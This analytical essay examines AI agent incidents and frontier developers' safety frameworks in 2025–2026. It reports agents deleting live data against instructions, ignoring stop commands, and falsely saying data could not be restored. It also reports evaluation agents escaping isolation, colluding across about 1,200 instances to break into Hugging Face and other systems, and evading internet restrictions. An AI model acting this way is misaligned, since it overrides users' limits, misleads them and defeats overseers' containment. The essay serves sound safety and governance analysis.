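In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a company whose tools let people build software by describing it, deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything without permission. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones. The company also promised a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss changes.

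Lemkin's instruction had marked the action as dangerous, but nothing enforced the instruction. Yan describes a similar case, in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Separating the databases is a much stronger safeguard than a firmer instruction, because an agent that ignores or misreads its instructions still can't reach the live data.

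After an outage in December 2025, Amazon began requiring a second person to review access to live systems. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a cloud service, and that the agent had chosen to delete and rebuild the system it was working on. The outage lasted 13 hours and affected a tool that customers in part of China use to track their costs. Amazon blamed human error, saying that an engineer had broader access than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any tool.

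Amazon's explanation may be right, but it doesn't support the reply. Somebody had given powerful access to an engineer who was using an agent, and Amazon added the extra review only after the outage. As with the 737 MAX and Fukushima, people learned from the failure which precaution had been missing. These failures were small enough for the companies to recover and learn from them.

By Anthropic's account, automated checks have also prevented harm. In one long session at the company, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and delete jobs that were using hundreds of chips to train models. Auto mode blocked the commands, which a tired engineer might have approved.

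### Which errors automation helps with

Automation seems to improve protection against recognizably dangerous commands, especially when they come after dozens of harmless ones and a person might be too bored to check carefully. Without it, many developers would realistically have had no check at all.

Automated review can also save people's attention for decisions where they are useful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for a fixed number of prompts and then tires. When the reviewer could handle 25 prompts well, sending 64% of a set of difficult actions for review let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while sending every action let through 57%. The result follows from Turan's assumption about fatigue, so it doesn't show how many prompts a real person can handle, but Anthropic's testers did get worse as the prompts accumulated. The company behind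 Cursor, a rival coding tool, says its automated review blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that only about 7% of conversations using it are interrupted at all. A developer could plausibly read prompts that arrive so rarely.

Developers may become worse at judging dangerous actions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review evidence that automation creep also erodes people's skills. They connect this to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. The evidence comes mostly from other kinds of work, but if it applies to coding, automated approval leaves developers with the hardest decisions and less practice at making them.

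Automation may also weaken protection against errors that the check can't recognise. Suppose 10,000 developers' agents try to run the same destructive command on the same day. If the developers refuse as often as Anthropic's testers did, about 1,360 of them stop it, and somebody probably raises the alarm. If one automated check approves the command for everyone, no one stops it and people learn of the problem only from the damage. Manual approval wouldn't have protected the other 8,640 developers, so its main advantage in this example is the early warning.

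Neither kind of review comes close to fully offsetting the errors that escape correction. A check that misses 11% of dangerous commands misses about one-eighth as many as the testers did, but in the earlier worked example, offsetting irreversible errors required a check that missed only one in 500. Backups, separate test systems and narrow permissions probably do more to close this gap than another reviewer would.

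Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This makes sense if people check more carefully when the stakes are real. But the advice relies on human review to catch the most harmful errors, and reviewers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86% of the dangerous commands.

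## Frontier AI developers: danger thresholds, competition and pauses

The makers of coding agents also have to decide what to do with a model that may be dangerous, often before anyone outside the company has used it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few others are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Most of them have promised to add protections as their models become more dangerous, which makes stronger safeguards for higher stakes a written policy. In 2026, these promises were tested by close competition and by a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations.

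### From a test result to a safeguard

A developer sets a danger threshold in advance, tests whether a new model reaches it, and adds the required protections if it does. For example, the developer might decide that a model able to guide a biology student through making a dangerous pathogen needs filters on its answers and strong security around its weights. If tests suggest that a new model can do this, the developer should have both protections in place before release.

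Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has four main thresholds.

| Threshold | What Anthropic thinks a developer should show |
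|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI significantly helps expert-backed teams to make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | The same, even against well-resourced attackers |
| AI has enough access and independence to sabotage a company or government in a way that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | The AI won't do so |
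| AI can fit two years of recent AI progress into one | All of the above to a higher standard, with protection against the developer's own staff, including its chief executive |

The April version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has fewer steps. Under it, the company tracks biological and chemical abilities, hacking, and the ability of AI to improve itself. It rates a model High if the model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

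On paper, these safeguards get much stricter as the danger grows. An airliner's maker has to meet a numerical limit, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Neither AI company sets a limit on how often its safeguards may fail, so nobody can calculate whether they would fully offset the higher stakes. The developer also writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the results. Boeing did much of this for the 737 MAX, but the FAA still had to approve the aircraft.

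The tests often can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached its threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like, so it also published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage. That seems a sensible way to handle an uncertain result, but it depends on the company being willing to question its own conclusion.

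The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the test. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High for hacking, and outside experts complained that the company hadn't added the required protections against the model acting on its own. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that those protections applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, an ability the model hadn't demonstrated. As with MCAS, a favourable classification removed the need for extra protection.

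### GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached a Critical rating for hacking. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI also required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs, although the monitoring uses about 20% more computing power. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began giving a limited set of organisations access to Astra two days later.

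The version OpenAI then planned for paying ChatGPT users refuses advanced hacking requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. As OpenAI's framework had promised, a higher rating led to tighter control during development and a narrower release, though the extra monitoring had a real downside.

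Restricting who can use a model mainly guards against misuse and does less to prevent attacks that nobody asked the model to make. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in simulations, with OpenAI's filters for hacking switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't describe the public product. But if the same difference held inside OpenAI, where staff sometimes run models without the filters, the company's other safeguards would have to become almost five times as effective to keep the number of such attacks from rising.

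Safeguards would also have to improve quickly. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating for hacking about seven months after its first High one. By contrast, the FAA took 23 years to update its main rule on system failures after an expert group advised it to.

### What Anthropic removed from its pledge

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. The promise applied whatever other companies did.

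Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed that unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but promises to stay in line with the recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

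Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which all parties would be better off if everyone held back, but any party that holds back alone loses out. If one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation hadn't arisen yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

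Suppose three companies each supply a third of the world's AI, and one is more careful than the other two. Suppose also that the yearly risk of a catastrophe would be 0.2% if all AI were built to the careful company's standards and 1% if it were all built to the others' standards. The combined risk is then about 0.73%. If the careful company leaves and the others take over its customers, the risk rises to 1%.

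But the careful company also competes with the other two. If this competition makes them hurry and raises the risk at their standards above 1.4%, the world would be safer without the careful company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admits something close to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that Anthropic can raise other companies' standards more easily when it leads, but that leading also accelerates the field. Any developer that believes itself the careful one can use the argument, and probably most of them do.

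The example also exaggerates how much a company would lose by pausing. A company that stops training its next model can keep selling and studying the current one. It falls behind its competitors gradually, so it has many options between an unlimited pause and no pause.

People also disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. An Anthropic insider, writing personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Both can be right, because Anthropic kept the option to change its promise and used it when keeping the promise looked likely to hurt the company. Anyone counting on the pause as a safeguard should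 have given it a fairly low chance of surviving competition.

In exchange, the new policy requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and Anthropic aims to have outsiders review these reports. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and will grade itself against them, though it says they aren't hard commitments. In April it clarified that it "remain[s] free" to pause whenever it thinks that's appropriate, but every company has that freedom without a policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

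### What OpenAI allows itself if a rival is careless

OpenAI had made its own exception for competition ten months earlier. When it announced the April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

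These conditions are sensible, and they prevent the worst kind of race, in which each company matches the lowest standard it can see. But the least careful developer can still affect how far OpenAI may lower its standard, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the change came soon after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

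The exception makes more sense for misuse than for accidents. If criminals can already get detailed hacking help from a rival's unprotected model, a second such model may add little danger, because they need only one. Accident risks, however, add up across companies. If each of two companies has a 1% chance of losing control of its own agents in a way that does serious harm, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%. A rival's carelessness therefore doesn't justify supervising one's own agents less closely. Accidents involving a company's own agents were the most prominent failures of 2026.

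### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had made the models less likely to refuse so that the test would show the most they could do, and it relied on isolation from the internet to contain the attacks. The isolation failed, and from 11 to 13 July the agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems.

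Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI, which was running the test, learned of the break-in only after that disclosure. It worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and said so the next day. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* attributed the break-in to a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), followed on 26 August and attributed it mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

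On the same day, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so a mundane goal was enough to lead to a real break-in.

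OpenAI had removed one layer of protection, the refusals, because the test required it. OpenAI also admitted, according to The Next Web, that it hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped. Safety therefore depended heavily on the isolation. Applying aviation's ban on single points of failure would have required working monitoring before the test could start.

The framework calls for safeguards before release if a model is rated High, and during development as well if it is rated Critical. This timing also left a gap, because a company has to run a dangerous test to determine a model's rating, before the protections that the result would trigger are in place. The developers surely knew that a hacking test was risky, since they had tried to isolate it, but recognising the stakes wasn't enough in this case.

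Other developers then found or admitted similar failures. Most of the dates below come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Developer and date of incident | What its agents broke into | How it became public | Time until the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected and disclosed it | 8–10 days |
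| Anthropic, from April | Three organisations | Anthropic reviewed its old evaluations | 3–4 months for the earliest |
| Google, May | Three companies | Google disclosed it after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal* | About 4 months |

Meta also disclosed in August that its Muse model had hacked a company during a test run by a security firm, Irregular. Meta blamed a mistaken setting that had given the model internet access. Anthropic also blamed badly configured evaluations for its three incidents. In the worst reported effect, a malicious program from one of its models ran on 15 systems. None of the companies has reported any injuries, and the reported harm is minor compared with what the same abilities could do to a hospital or a power grid.

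Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. If ten of those runs caused the three break-ins (the true number may differ), a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 7% chance of including any of them. An ordinary spot check would probably have found nothing and made the isolation look reliable. Anthropic overcame this selection into the tail only by searching every run.

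The incidents continued after the companies had good reason to be alert. On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and disclosed the incident within about five days. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September the research group Transluce described attempts to hack a Canadian government website. The attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce didn't confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

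### Training pauses and a shelved model

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. The pause lasted two weeks and covered work meant for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company insisted the new measures were part of a general tightening as models improve, not simply a reaction to the break-in. The two explanations are hard to separate, since OpenAI had known for months that its models were good at hacking but made the extra monitoring mandatory only after July.

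In the same week, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks under the Preparedness Framework and given its duties to other groups. Spreading the work could bring safety staff closer to the people who train models, but it could also leave nobody responsible for raising objections.

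On 31 August Anthropic said that it had stopped outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's broadest pause came in late September, after the incident with the outside chatbot, and halted other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. OpenAI said this hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* It isn't clear exactly when the pause ended, but OpenAI was launching advanced products again by 5 November, when it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, according to the announcements listed in OpenAI's *Safety*.

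OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the best evidence from the frontier companies that caution can work before a model is released. Researchers found a dangerous tendency and objected, and the company gave up a flagship product in a very competitive market. However, the earlier incidents had taught researchers what to look for and had made the tendency embarrassing to ignore.

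In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the safeguards the company now uses at each stage. OpenAI contains models during research, monitors them when staff use them, and adds protections against misuse before customers use them. If these safeguards are independent of each other, they fix the overreliance on isolation that caused a lot of trouble in July.

### The announcements of 30 November

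On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and better protection against theft of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

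Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is using the delay to move staff to safety and security work. Dozens of technical employees have already moved, and more than 100 others are moving. The company has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Smaller research projects continue.

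Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, but it may use it for safety and security work. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

How much this matters depends on how often a company trains new models. If it trained one every four months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of such research about 12% of the time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep it out 50–75% of the time. The company could keep using the previous model during the wait, so research would slow rather than stop.

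OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, came a few hours later. It mostly proposed rules for everyone, whereas Anthropic had announced a delay and a new rule for itself. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with safeguards in place before it passes each threshold. They also want common standards, so that a company that takes longer to test its systems doesn't lose out to one that hurries.

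Anthropic kept releasing products too. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But it postponed the general release of some more advanced models, which hadn't met its standards, and limited its own staff's use of one while testing continued. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the delays "costly".

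### Whether the caution rises with the danger

Events in 2026 can be read as support for the argument that extra caution in high-stakes settings makes up for the errors that escape correction. As models became more dangerous, OpenAI and Anthropic held back models they could have sold. OpenAI restricted Astra and shelved its successor, and Anthropic delayed a model before it had done any damage.

The other reading is that the companies become careful only after a failure mild enough to learn from, and only while their rivals are slowing down too. Most of the record fits the first condition. OpenAI's stricter monitoring and its two pauses followed break-ins or near misses, and Anthropic searched its old evaluations after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The 737 MAX and Fukushima followed the same pattern, with much larger losses. Narayanan and Kapoor are reassured by how small the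 losses from the AI incidents were, but nothing guarantees that the first serious failure of a more capable model will be as mild.

The second half fits less well. Anthropic announced its delay while at least one big rival was speeding up. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI was also launching products again. So competitive pressure didn't prevent the delay, although it may well have shortened it.

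The delay was also small by some measures. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project calculates that it postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research carries on. He suspects his model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait looks more useful. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures come from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, so the comparison between measures is more trustworthy than any single number.

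Anthropic's progress has sped up by more than the training delay slows it. METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that it was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. At that pace, a year that included a six-week halt to all progress would still bring as much progress as about 21 months at the old pace.

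More fundamentally, a company can't wait much longer than its lead. Amodei writes that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. If Anthropic leads by three months, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. If safety required a two-year delay, no company could wait that long alone without falling far behind. How long a company can wait therefore depends on the size of its lead, not on the size of the danger, just as a judgment-proof firm's care depends on its assets. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and therefore an agreement with China. Amodei seems to think much less would be enough, and this is probably their largest disagreement.

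Outsiders also can't easily check a voluntary delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. In October, Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its share prospectus. The blog accepts that this makes the delay more believable, since a false statement there would carry legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the essay. They closed almost 16% higher, although a stock index was adding the company that day, which forces some funds to buy. The rise could mean that caution is good for business, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, or that investors thought a six-week delay was too short to matter.

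Independent evaluators inside the companies could help with this problem, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised them roughly the access an employee has. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the companies deserve credit but haven't provided everything they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from former employees. When Jan Leike resigned as a head of safety research at OpenAI in May 2024, he said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". In September 2026 NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic before his shares vested, warning that AI could kill everyone. People who leave are more worried than the average employee, so they may not be representative. But they have seen decisions that outsiders can't, and Coxon, at least, had a financial reason to stay and keep quiet. Amodei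 argues that recruitment pushes companies towards safety. He says new employees often tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it.

Others distrust the calls for regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, says that regulating frontier developers would let the established ones write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people accuse Anthropic of this. The concern is reasonable, because a testing regime that costs a large company little could stop a smaller one from reaching the frontier. But Amodei also wants to keep developers legally liable for harm they cause carelessly, and to let states pass stricter laws than Congress does. A company that mainly wanted protection from competitors would more likely ask for the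 opposite. Le Pogam's other objection, that Amodei says little about how to control officials with the power to stop a model, is harder to answer.

January will be a better test than the announcements were. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if its safety work isn't good enough, but Google and OpenAI may be releasing stronger models by then.
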